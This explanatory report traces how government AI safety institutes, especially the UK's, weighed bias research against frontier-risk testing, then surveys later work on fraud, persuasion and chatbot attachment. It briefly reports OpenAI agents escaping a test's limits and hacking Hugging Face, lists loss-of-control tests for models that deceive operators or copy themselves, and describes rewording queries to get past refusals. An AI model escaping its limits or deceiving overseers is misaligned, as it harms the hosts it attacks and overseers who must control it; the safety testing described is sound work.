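# How government AI safety institutes decided between studying bias and studying frontier risk

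## What is an AI safety institute, and who decides what it studies?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks, usually without the power to regulate. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India followed over the next fifteen months, and the European Union set up an AI Office that does much of the same work but is also a regulator. The UK renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and the US has renamed its own twice, but "AI safety institute" remains the common term for the group.

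AI safety institutes are small, and AI can do harm in many ways. Each government therefore had to decide whether its institute would study harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination by automated systems, or the dangers of the most capable models, or both. An institute's remit is the set of risks and tasks it is given or chooses for itself.

### What the institutes do

Most of an AI safety institute's work is testing. An evaluation puts an AI model through a fixed set of tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. The UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that, in the UK institute's tests, the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Institutes test some models before the public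 can use them, which is called pre-deployment testing. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic gave the UK institute its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model to test before release, and the US institute also received the results.

The institutes also write guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency that houses the US institute, is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft advice about how to measure the help an AI model gives its user. The institutes work together internationally too. Ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to form an international network of institutes. The UK institute ran the first international scientific report on AI safety, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired.

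Most AI safety institutes cannot license a model, ban it or fine its developer. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the UK institute is not a regulator and relies on companies' goodwill. Goodwill does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's. The EU's AI Office is the exception, because it enforces a law.

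The US position has become harder to describe. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that a Senate bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The US may therefore have a licence requirement in practice, although no statute gives the institute itself a veto.

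### Frontier risk, present harm and two meanings of "bias"

Frontier risk is severe harm that the most capable AI models could enable or cause, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so a model can leave the category without changing, as better models are released.

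FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one example, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the testing company Scale AI developed with the US institute. The questions cover topics such as how to synthesise a compound, where the same steps could produce something useful or something dangerous. The test is meant to show how much a novice could gain by asking a model. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. These results are indirect evidence about the risk, because a novice given a correct answer might still be unable to make anything in a laboratory.

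Present harm is harm that AI systems already do to people, such as discrimination, privacy loss, fraud and wrongful decisions. Even a simple system can cause it, as when a bank's software denies a woman a loan that it would have given to a man with the same income and credit record.

The two kinds of harm differ more in how capable the system must be and how severe the harm could become than in when the harm occurs. Their names suggest that one lies in the future and the other in the present, which is no longer quite right. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from a committee chair to the AI minister, asks about an incident in July 2026 in which several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

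Sociotechnical evaluation means testing a system together with the people who use it and the setting they use it in. Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Testing the model alone means comparing its rankings with those of expert doctors. In a sociotechnical evaluation, testers would have nurses use the software on a simulated busy shift and watch whether the nurses catch its mistakes, and whether they miss more of them for elderly patients than for young ones. The method suits present harms particularly well because so many of them arise from how an office or a ward uses a tool, but it can equally be used to study frontier risks, for example by observing a novice chemist working with a chatbot.

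Governments have used the word "bias" for two different things. Discriminatory bias is a system treating people worse because of sex, race, age, class or a similar trait. Ideological bias is a system's outputs leaning towards a political or state position, which is what the US government has meant by the word since 2025. To test for discriminatory bias, a researcher might send a recruitment tool pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and compare the scores. To test for ideological bias, the researcher might ask a chatbot about abortion or the status of Taiwan and grade the answers for slant. A model could pass either test and fail the other. An institute that reports work on "bias" may therefore have done nothing about discrimination, and an institute may still measure political slant after dropping "bias" from its remit.

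### Who fixes the remit

Legislation is the firmest way to set what an institute studies. The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office duties that it cannot drop on its own. The US institute has no comparable basis in law. In June 2026, two and a half years after the institute was founded, a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

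Without a statute, the executive can set and change an institute's remit by itself. The White House announced the US institute just after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and a later president can quickly revoke an executive order. In June 2025, at President Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). Congress did not vote on the change. UK ministers can similarly redirect their institute by letter or announcement.

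An institute may not have enough money to do everything its founding document assigns. Congress had appropriated nothing for the US institute when it began, according to *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter from the weeks of the Bletchley summit. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The June 2026 bill would authorise $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient for the responsibilities the bill assigns. He proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew the right figure. An institute in that position will leave some of its remit undone, and somebody has to choose which part.

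Staff often decide what an institute studies. Early senior hires included Paul Christiano in the US, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and Geoffrey Irving in the UK, known for work on debate between AI systems as a safety method. People with that background will probably see the behaviour of large models as the central problem, while labour economists or discrimination lawyers would probably start elsewhere. Turnover also matters. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the US institute hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, that the successor left after a few months, and that the head of NIST was filling in.

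A parent agency's habits and other programmes can affect what an institute studies. NIST, the US institute's parent, writes voluntary standards and has no tradition of policing companies. It also ran a separate programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, so a topic missing from the institute's work could still be studied elsewhere in NIST. Japan put its institute in an information-technology agency under the economy and trade ministry, and strengthening the business environment is among its goals. Formal placement doesn't always show who an institute answers to. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the US institute's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would influence the findings, while others hoped the change would bring the institute more prominence and money. The account relies on anonymous sources,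 and the White House did not answer specific questions about it.

Companies also influence what an institute studies, because an institute without legal powers can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over. At the time of the Bletchley summit, eight leading developers agreed to give several governments early access to their models. Brundage and colleagues found that, in general, developers give outside assessors non-public information under private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. In the DualChem project, however, the government chose to study chemistry, according to Scale's policy chief.

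Voluntary access may skew an institute's remit in another way. A contract with a model developer gives the institute access to the model but not to the banks, hospitals or welfare offices that use such models, and much discriminatory bias can only be found there.

### The first wave and the others

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, an October 2024 policy brief by Araujo, Fort and Guest, was the fullest early attempt to classify these bodies. It put the UK, US and Japanese institutes in a "first wave". All three were technical bodies inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than AI in general, and none had regulatory powers. The UK's example strongly influenced the other two. The UK institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and turned into the institute that autumn.

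The EU's AI Office appeared at about the same time, but Araujo and colleagues treated it separately because it regulates the whole European AI market. Singapore had repurposed an existing research centre, and Canada had announced an institute. Both looked potentially similar to the first wave, though little information was available about either. France put more weight on innovation, so Araujo and colleagues wondered whether a second wave was coming that might also appeal to countries such as India.

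The classification is useful for comparing powers and structure, but less so for explaining the choice between bias and frontier risk. It takes its meaning of "safety" from the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley, which placed particular safety risks at the frontier, so a focus on frontier risk is partly built into the category. Yet the UK institute, the model for the whole group, began with four areas of risk, including societal impacts. The brief does record a later complaint from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who argued in May 2024 that the usual tests cover bias and fairness poorly and that examining a model in isolation reveals too little about its effects in use.

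| Jurisdiction | Founded | Parent body | Legal basis | Funding | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No statute; ministerial decision | £100 million at first; roughly $80 million a year by 2026 | AI Security Institute |
| US | November 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | No statute; executive decision | $10 million a year | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
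| EU | Early 2024 | European Commission | EU AI Act | €46.5 million for set-up | AI Office |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | Unclear in 2024 | AI Safety Institute |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation of an existing centre | $37 million for set-up in 2022 | Digital Trust Centre, as Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
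| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | – | AI Safety Institute |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision, with money from the 2024 budget | C$50 million | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| France | January 2025 | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the Directorate General for Enterprise | Government decision | Unclear in 2024 | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) |
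| India | January 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Government programme, the IndiaAI Mission | – | IndiaAI Safety Institute |

The UK and US names are those in use in November 2026, and the others date from each body's founding. The UK's $80 million is inferred from the Associated Press's statement that the US institute gets about an eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. That is far more than the annual share of the original £100 million, which Araujo and colleagues say covers the period to 2030. The UK institute's parent department is also less certain than the table suggests. The institute's directors published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on a website that still places the institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but by September 2026 the AI minister was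 working from the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

### The remit on paper and the work published

An institute's publications can be quite different from the work described in its founding document. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues wrote that evaluations were the core of all three first-wave institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan, but only the UK had by then published significant work on specific evaluations. The US had detailed plans, including one to document "the range of existing risks" from advanced models. Japan had said that its institute would do no research and development of its own.

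The US institute shows that what an institute publishes can later diverge from the work it is assigned. Its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, assigns it evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and does not mention bias. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why it had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. That autumn, it still published DualChem and the draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps its user.

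An institute's publications are a better guide to what it studies than its founding documents, but they are incomplete. Results of pre-deployment tests can be shared only with the developer, and findings about weapons may be too dangerous to publish. When a risk appears in a founding document but in no later publication, the institute may have dropped it or studied it in private. Private study is a plausible explanation for nerve agents, but much less so for a recruitment tool that marks women down, because keeping those findings secret would protect hardly anyone except the vendor.

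## Why did the UK institute list bias in 2023 and rule it out in 2025?

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, announced the UK institute at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he promised that it would explore every risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. He mentioned bias only once and spent much longer on weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks and the possibility of losing control of AI, though he told the public that nobody needed to lose sleep over that last risk yet.

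*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, a UK government press release of 2 November, repeated the promise almost word for word. The promise now applied to frontier models, which the institute would test before and after release. Ministers also said the institute would provide tools for checking training data for bias.

### The founding paper

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which went to Parliament that month as command paper CP 960, set out four areas for the institute's early evaluations:

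- Dual-use capabilities: how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, acquire a weapon or run a large disinformation campaign.
- Societal impacts: psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs and reasoning, damage to democracy and trust in institutions, and systemic discrimination.
- System safety and security: how well a model's safeguards hold up when people try to break them.
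- Loss of control: whether a model can deceive its human operators, copy itself or adapt when they try to intervene.

The original remit therefore included discriminatory bias, under two names. The government expected existing harms to increase as AI spread through society. It planned to study some of these harms after systems were released, using incident reports and usage data, and to build on the work of bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Its definition of AI safety covered social and economic harm to individuals and groups. The institute's scope also included narrow systems with a high potential for harm, so a welfare agency's fraud detector could in principle have qualified.

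The paper also left the institute free to neglect bias. The institute's main mission was to minimise surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, and discrimination by algorithms was already well known in 2023. The institute was also to concentrate on the most advanced systems and on research that universities and companies could not or did not do, and bias already had a large academic literature. The government said only that early evaluations would "likely" cover the four areas, and it assigned no money, staff or deadline to any of them.

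### The bias experiments of 2024

The institute (AISI under both of its names) published two bias experiments in its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* in February 2024.

The first concerned representative bias, or bias in how a system depicts groups of people. Bianchi and colleagues had found in 2023 that image generators produced stereotyped pictures when prompts included character traits or other descriptions of people. AISI ran the same prompts on a wider range of newer models, both open and closed, and took the first 12 images from each. The newer models made better pictures, but the stereotypes persisted. When the prompt was "a poor white person", some models still produced mostly people who were not white.

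The second experiment, which AISI designed itself, tested for allocative bias, meaning bias in how a system distributes opportunities. Researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with different school interests, hobbies and personalities, then varied only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class. The language model played a friend who had come to know the teenager over time, a role some existing apps also play, and recommended a career.

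In the example AISI reported, the teenager liked French and history. When the parents were affluent, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When they were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

That is a large difference for a detail that has no bearing on what the teenager is good at. The test was also better designed than many earlier bias tests, because AISI chose an outcome that could affect what a person earns. But the write-up has only one worked example, from a model that AISI did not name. It doesn't give the number of runs or comparable figures for sex, although AISI reported bias on that trait too. AISI also didn't test whether real teenagers would take the advice.

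AISI had already shown this work to delegates at Bletchley, so most or all of it predates the institute's formal launch. AISI said the summit demonstrations were meant to acquaint policymakers with the state of the field and were not robust research. It said it would build on the bias work with studies of realistic users, but would focus particularly on psychological effects and effects on what people believe.

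The official description of "societal impacts" had also changed. It now covered how people are affected by interacting with AI and the tasks they use it for, and no longer contained the words "bias" and "discrimination". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, still described a broad programme that month. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) called the first major project "the sociotechnical evaluation of frontier AI systems". He announced that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, would lead the work on societal impacts. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the ethics of algorithms whose appointment as a research director Hogarth had announced in October, would not continue in the post, partly so that she could concentrate on other projects. Summerfield's appointment fits the new description, because a cognitive neuroscientist is a more obvious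 choice to study persuasion and emotional reliance on chatbots than to study discrimination, but it does not prove that anyone had decided to stop studying bias.

### What the institute published before the renaming

In May 2024 AISI released its first technical results, on five publicly available language models. It gave the models hacking puzzles, more than 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology, and software tasks to complete without supervision. It also tried to bypass their safeguards. Within seven months of the founding paper, AISI had test results for three of the paper's four priorities. It had none for the fourth, societal impacts, although it said it was researching how AI systems directly affect their users.

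AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published the same day, named agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, as the likely next subject. Hogarth was particularly interested in whether agents could help criminals act. He also wrote that many risks would come from how people deploy a model rather than from the model itself, which is the usual argument for studying discrimination in context. The institute responded with a programme on society's resilience to AI. In October, AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* invited outside researchers to apply for up to £200,000 each to study the broader societal risks of deployed AI.

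Research on bias was still eligible for that money. According to the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), the institute had invited applications on topics including AI reinforcing social biases in transport and emergency services. So by late 2024 the institute was willing to pay others to study bias, while its own published tests covered other topics.

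That November, the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reviewed its first year. *Our First Year* reported evaluations of 16 models and listed "the impacts on society" among the subjects of the institute's tests. It did not mention bias, and said the institute focused particularly on "the gravest of risks". The joint British and American tests of the time had the same emphasis. NIST listed biology, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development among the four domains tested for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November. For OpenAI's o1 in December, it listed only those three.

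AISI lists 23 posts from 2024 on its website. Judging by their titles and summaries, only the February evaluation paper reports a bias experiment, and no post announces a tool for finding bias in training data. A September post is about whether people want AI to behave like a human, so social research had not stopped. A list of blog posts can miss academic papers, but secrecy probably doesn't explain the lack of bias work, since the institute published findings on chemistry and hacking.

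### The renaming of February 2025

Labour won the general election of July 2024, and Peter Kyle became technology secretary. On 14 February 2025 he renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. The UK government's press release for the event, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would study serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In the same release, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security from the start.

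In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle gave a reason for leaving bias out. He said the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

Ten days later Kyle explained the change to Parliament in two documents that differ in emphasis. In a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and that the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. This wording describes existing work and would allow a little bias research. On the same day, Kyle (2025) set a limit on future work in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, writing that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias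 or freedom of speech". He added that his department was dealing with those matters through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance.

In the founding paper, the government never asked the institute to study freedom of speech. Kyle paired it with bias, which made the decision sound like a refusal to police opinions. That is closer to the ideological sense of "bias" than to the discriminatory one. But the letter leaves little doubt that he was excluding discriminatory bias too, because the Fairness Innovation Challenge funds work on "bias and discrimination".

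Kyle dropped the harm an AI system does to people in ordinary use, with no criminal or hostile state involved and no loss of control. Both present harms and future dangers remained. The remit now explicitly included fraud and child sexual abuse material, which are present harms. Loss of control, the most speculative item in the founding paper, also remained a concern. Meyer wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be looking at AI running amok, and the press release does not mention that risk, but Kyle told the Munich audience that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

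### Had the institute always focused on security?

Kyle's claim is wrong as a description of the remit. The founding paper included biased outputs and systemic discrimination in one of four priority areas, and Sunak had used bias as his example of how broad the institute's work would be. Hogarth's remark about security "from the start" is also hard to reconcile with his progress report from a year earlier.

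The claim is much closer to the truth as a description of the tests the institute had been publishing. The institute had published its only bias results a year before the renaming, from work done largely for the summit. Its published model tests since then had covered weapons, hacking, autonomy and safeguards. In an interview that Brooksl reported, Kyle said he was changing the name to be honest with the public about "the work we're actually doing", and referred to what he had seen in his six or seven months in office. The programme already focused heavily on security when he arrived, so he may well have been accurately describing what the staff showed him.

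The institute's next director described the change as more than a relabelling, writing in *Our 2025 year in review* that "we've shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name" (Beaumont, 2025). The best description is probably that researchers moved away from bias during 2024 and Kyle then made the move official. Making it official still mattered, because before February 2025 a new research director could have revived the bias work under the founding paper, while afterwards that would have meant going against a minister's stated policy.

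### The critics

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut attention to bias from the scope of its AI institute. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said that the government had previously committed to tackling the harms of bias through that institute and that it was unclear whether it still had any plan to tackle them. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI.

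The trade journalist Mark Say quoted more of Birtwistle's statement in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Birtwistle cited Bengio's International AI Safety Report for its finding that AI systems can amplify social and political biases and cause discriminatory outcomes. Kyle cited the same report, in his speech and in both documents for Parliament, for its warning about models acting without human direction. Anyone who accepted the report as a fair summary of the science had grounds to study both kinds of risk, but could not use it to decide which of them this institute should take on.

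Kyle's letter of 24 February partly answers Birtwistle's question about who would do the work on bias, because it names two programmes. The press release had not named any other body to do it, and Meyer had asked the government who would monitor bias but had received no reply by the time of publication. Neither Kyle nor the founding paper had described the two programmes as a replacement for testing frontier models, however. Unreleased models were the one thing the institute could examine that most other bodies could not.

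Kyle's argument about scientists and politicians deserves more attention than the critics gave it, because a technical body has no democratic mandate to decide which differences in treatment are unfair. But Parliament has already decided this for many traits in the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits discrimination by sex, race, age and several other characteristics. The Act covers sex but not social class, the two traits in the career-advice experiment, so Kyle's objection applies to at most half of the experiment. Even for class, the researchers could report that the recommendation changed from diplomat to historian and let others judge whether that was wrong.

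Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, was more worried about training data. Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, told The Independent that if the government ignored what data goes into AI models, the largest internet platforms would decide that instead. The founding paper had proposed tools for checking training data, but the institute had announced none by the time Dudfield spoke.

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, responded to the renaming with a statement from its chief AI scientist (Khlaaf, 2025). Khlaaf was concerned that armed forces and security agencies would adopt frontier models after superficial checks, and wanted evaluations kept separate from partnerships with industry, but did not mention discrimination. The government had announced the renaming in the same press release as an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the UK institute tests. Three months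 earlier, Ilott and Leung had written that the UK institute's tests were not safety certificates. This answers part of Khlaaf's complaint, but a purchaser might still treat the tests as certificates.

Ayesha Bhatti, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought the institute's focus on risk was already too narrow before the rebrand. *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* complained that Kyle was "doubling down" on that focus. Bhatti wanted an institute that would help people put AI to use.

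### Washington, growth and dangerous capabilities

Meyer thought the renaming appeared to be part of a new British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with President Trump. The timing supports this. Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January. At the Paris AI summit, in the same week as Kyle's speech, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, and the UK and the US both declined to sign the declaration. Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) says the British government cited national security and "global governance" as its reasons. According to Meyer, many observers attributed the American refusal partly to the declaration's language on inclusion. The Trump administration could have similarly disliked a British institute that studied discrimination.

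TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* relays a Guardian report in which anonymous Labour sources said ministers were holding back an AI bill to please the Trump administration. If that is right, the same ministers could have had the same motive for renaming the institute. But the institute's published tests had moved away from bias by May 2024, six months before Trump won the election. The UK also dropped "safety" from its institute's name four months before the US did, so Kyle may have been anticipating American policy, but he wasn't copying the American institute's new name.

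Economic growth was the motive the government stated most openly. Kyle presented the renaming as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy", and the press release linked a revitalised institute to public confidence and faster adoption. This motive explains the tone of the announcement better than its content, because it does not by itself explain why a minister would keep work on chemical weapons and drop work on discrimination. Sunak's government had also argued in 2023 that safety work would increase adoption, and had included bias in that work. As Birtwistle argued, a scandal over a biased benefits system could damage public confidence as much as a cyberattack.

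The third explanation, which has the best evidence, is that dangerous capabilities really were growing. Kyle told Onwurah that the capabilities most relevant to national security had shown a "clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months, and AISI's measurements supported him. The accuracy of language models on a set of 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. By May 2024, most of the five models AISI tested were answering harder questions in chemistry and biology about as well as experts with doctorates or relevant work experience. Safeguards had not kept up. Under simple attacks, every model tested complied with almost every harmful request at least once in five attempts. Like the DualChem scores, these results are only indirect evidence of danger, but they gave a government with privileged access to the models good reason to look further. The rapid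 growth in cyber capabilities that Kanishka Narayan described to Parliament in 2026 suggests that the concern was justified.

AISI's small staff made the choice more pressing. It had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 and just over 30 technical researchers in May, and it said it lacked the capacity to evaluate every model that companies released. It chose significant, plausible risks on which it or its partners had expertise, and its government partners were strong on weapons and cybersecurity. Given this, a research director could reasonably have assigned nearly everyone to security without a minister telling them to.

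None of this shows that bias had become less of a problem or explains why Kyle excluded it by name. In AISI's own image experiment, stereotypes persisted as the models improved. Neither the letter nor the written statement includes an estimate of how many researchers the exclusion would free for security work, and by early 2025 the number was probably small. Kyle could have expanded the security teams without changing the founding paper's list. The public exclusion makes more sense as a political signal, and its plausible audiences include the Trump administration, British voters and AI companies. The case that it was aimed at Washington in particular rests on the timing and Kyle's choice of words, because the anonymous Labour sources were talking about the bill, not the institute.

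## What has the UK institute studied since it was renamed?

In May 2025, three months after Kyle's announcement, AISI published *Our Research Agenda*, which covers six risk domains. The work on cyber misuse, dual-use science (mainly chemistry and biology) and autonomous systems continued the 2024 tests. The other three domains, criminal misuse, human influence and societal resilience, concern how AI affects ordinary people. AISI therefore continued societal research after the renaming, and some of it was new. Ministers had announced the criminal misuse team together with the new name, and AISI called societal resilience "a new research activity for 2025".

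When AISI chose the domains in its agenda, it considered whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI particularly worsens it, and whether a government body is best placed to work on solutions. The agenda does not contain the words "bias" or "discrimination".

### Criminal misuse

The criminal misuse team studies how much a frontier model helps criminals beyond what the internet and the dark web already offer. The team works with the Home Office (the UK's interior ministry), police and national security officials to identify plausible ways criminals could use AI against people in the UK. It then tests models against those scenarios.

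The basic test measures whether a model complies with requests for help with crime. AISI and its government partners wrote queries asking for technical help with selected crimes. Some are openly criminal, while others could also come from someone with an innocent reason to ask. AISI built a much larger set by repeating the queries or rewording them without changing their meaning. Rewording matters because a model may refuse a request in one form and answer it in another. AISI then put the queries to a variety of models, and a language model graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A high share of substantial answers suggests that the developer has not trained the model well enough to refuse. AISI tells developers about the gaps it finds.

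AISI acknowledged that these tests used only text, consisted of a single question and answer each, and measured only compliance. The last limit is the most serious, because a model can comply and still be of little use. A "substantial" answer may only repeat what a web search would have found.

AISI addressed two of these limits in a study of fraud released in February 2026. In *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues worked with police and policy experts to build longer tests that follow romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft through several steps, as a real fraudster would. AISI ran 20,000 evaluations on 14 models and found that text-based models gave little practical help, according to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026). "Uncensored"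 open-weight models, which anyone can download, posed a higher risk than closed models with guardrails.

This result is reassuring about text, but less so about fraud in general, because the tests left out cloned voices and faked video, which are probably what make an impersonated chief executive convincing. AISI knew about this gap. It had listed realistic audio, video and images among its main concerns in *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* (2025), and it was hiring a researcher to build tests for them. In the same month as the fraud study, it announced a partnership with the voice-AI company ElevenLabs on the security and societal effects of synthetic speech.

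Child sexual abuse material was only an "emerging area" in the agenda, but by December 2025 the work had produced practical guidance. Thorn (2025), an American child-safety organisation, wrote a protocol with AISI that covers training, release, hosting and moderation. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, AISI explained that it had also helped shape a law that would let authorised organisations test, under strict conditions, whether a model can produce such images. Testers needed the law because making or possessing the images is a crime, even to check a safeguard.

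The government announced the law in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, after reports of AI-generated abuse images had more than doubled in a year. A child-protection group quoted in the announcement said the material makes girls in particular less safe. AISI thus works on a harm that affects girls more than boys, but treats it as a crime rather than as discrimination.

### Human influence

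The human influence team mostly runs experiments on people who are using AI, so it does more sociotechnical evaluation than any other part of the institute. AISI chose Chris Summerfield in 2024 to lead its work on societal impacts. He is now its research director and co-wrote the studies of companionship, advice and sycophancy described below.

The team's largest experiment is on political persuasion. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published it in *Science* in December 2025, and AISI summarised it in *How do AI models persuade?*. Nearly 77,000 people each talked with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model to persuade the participant of one of 707 political positions, using one of eight strategies such as telling stories or citing many facts. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their final opinions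 with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, making them 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the individual, the technique that had caused the most public worry, added less than one percentage point. Training a model on examples of successful persuasion mattered more than the model's size. With that training, a small open-source model could match or exceed much larger ones, so a propagandist would not need a frontier model.

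The changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. AISI warned against concluding that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model that has to produce more and more facts may run out of reliable ones.

The experiment measured how well a model can persuade someone who has agreed to talk with it. AISI said it was unclear whether people would choose to have such long, fact-heavy conversations outside a study. Its research on voters is closer to ordinary use. In a survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters for AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. AISI also compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot and people who used internet search. Both groups came to believe more true claims and fewer false ones,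 to almost exactly the same extent. AISI therefore has good evidence that models can persuade people, but no evidence yet that they have misled British voters on a large scale.

Emotional reliance is the team's other main subject. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend its user. They identified a direction in the internal representations of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, and added λ times that direction while the model was running. The chatbot was at its warmest and most personal at λ = 1, behaved as usual at λ = 0, and was cold and formal at λ = −1. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked with one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only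 one conversation.

In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Participants still grew more attached over time. They became sadder about their conversations ending, and the increase was steeper with the relationship-seeking versions. People who had used these versions were also keener to seek AI companionship in future, yet the versions brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health.

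About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. One additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. This rose to one additional person for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters instead of politics.

"Dependency" here describes trends in survey answers, not a clinical diagnosis, and a month is a short time to form a habit. The results for different strengths of friendliness are more worrying. Attachment peaked at about λ = 0.5, and very intense friendliness put people off. Kirk and colleagues compared 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that the median 2025 model was equivalent to λ = 0.28, after a clear upward trend. Companies were therefore moving towards the level that produced the most attachment.

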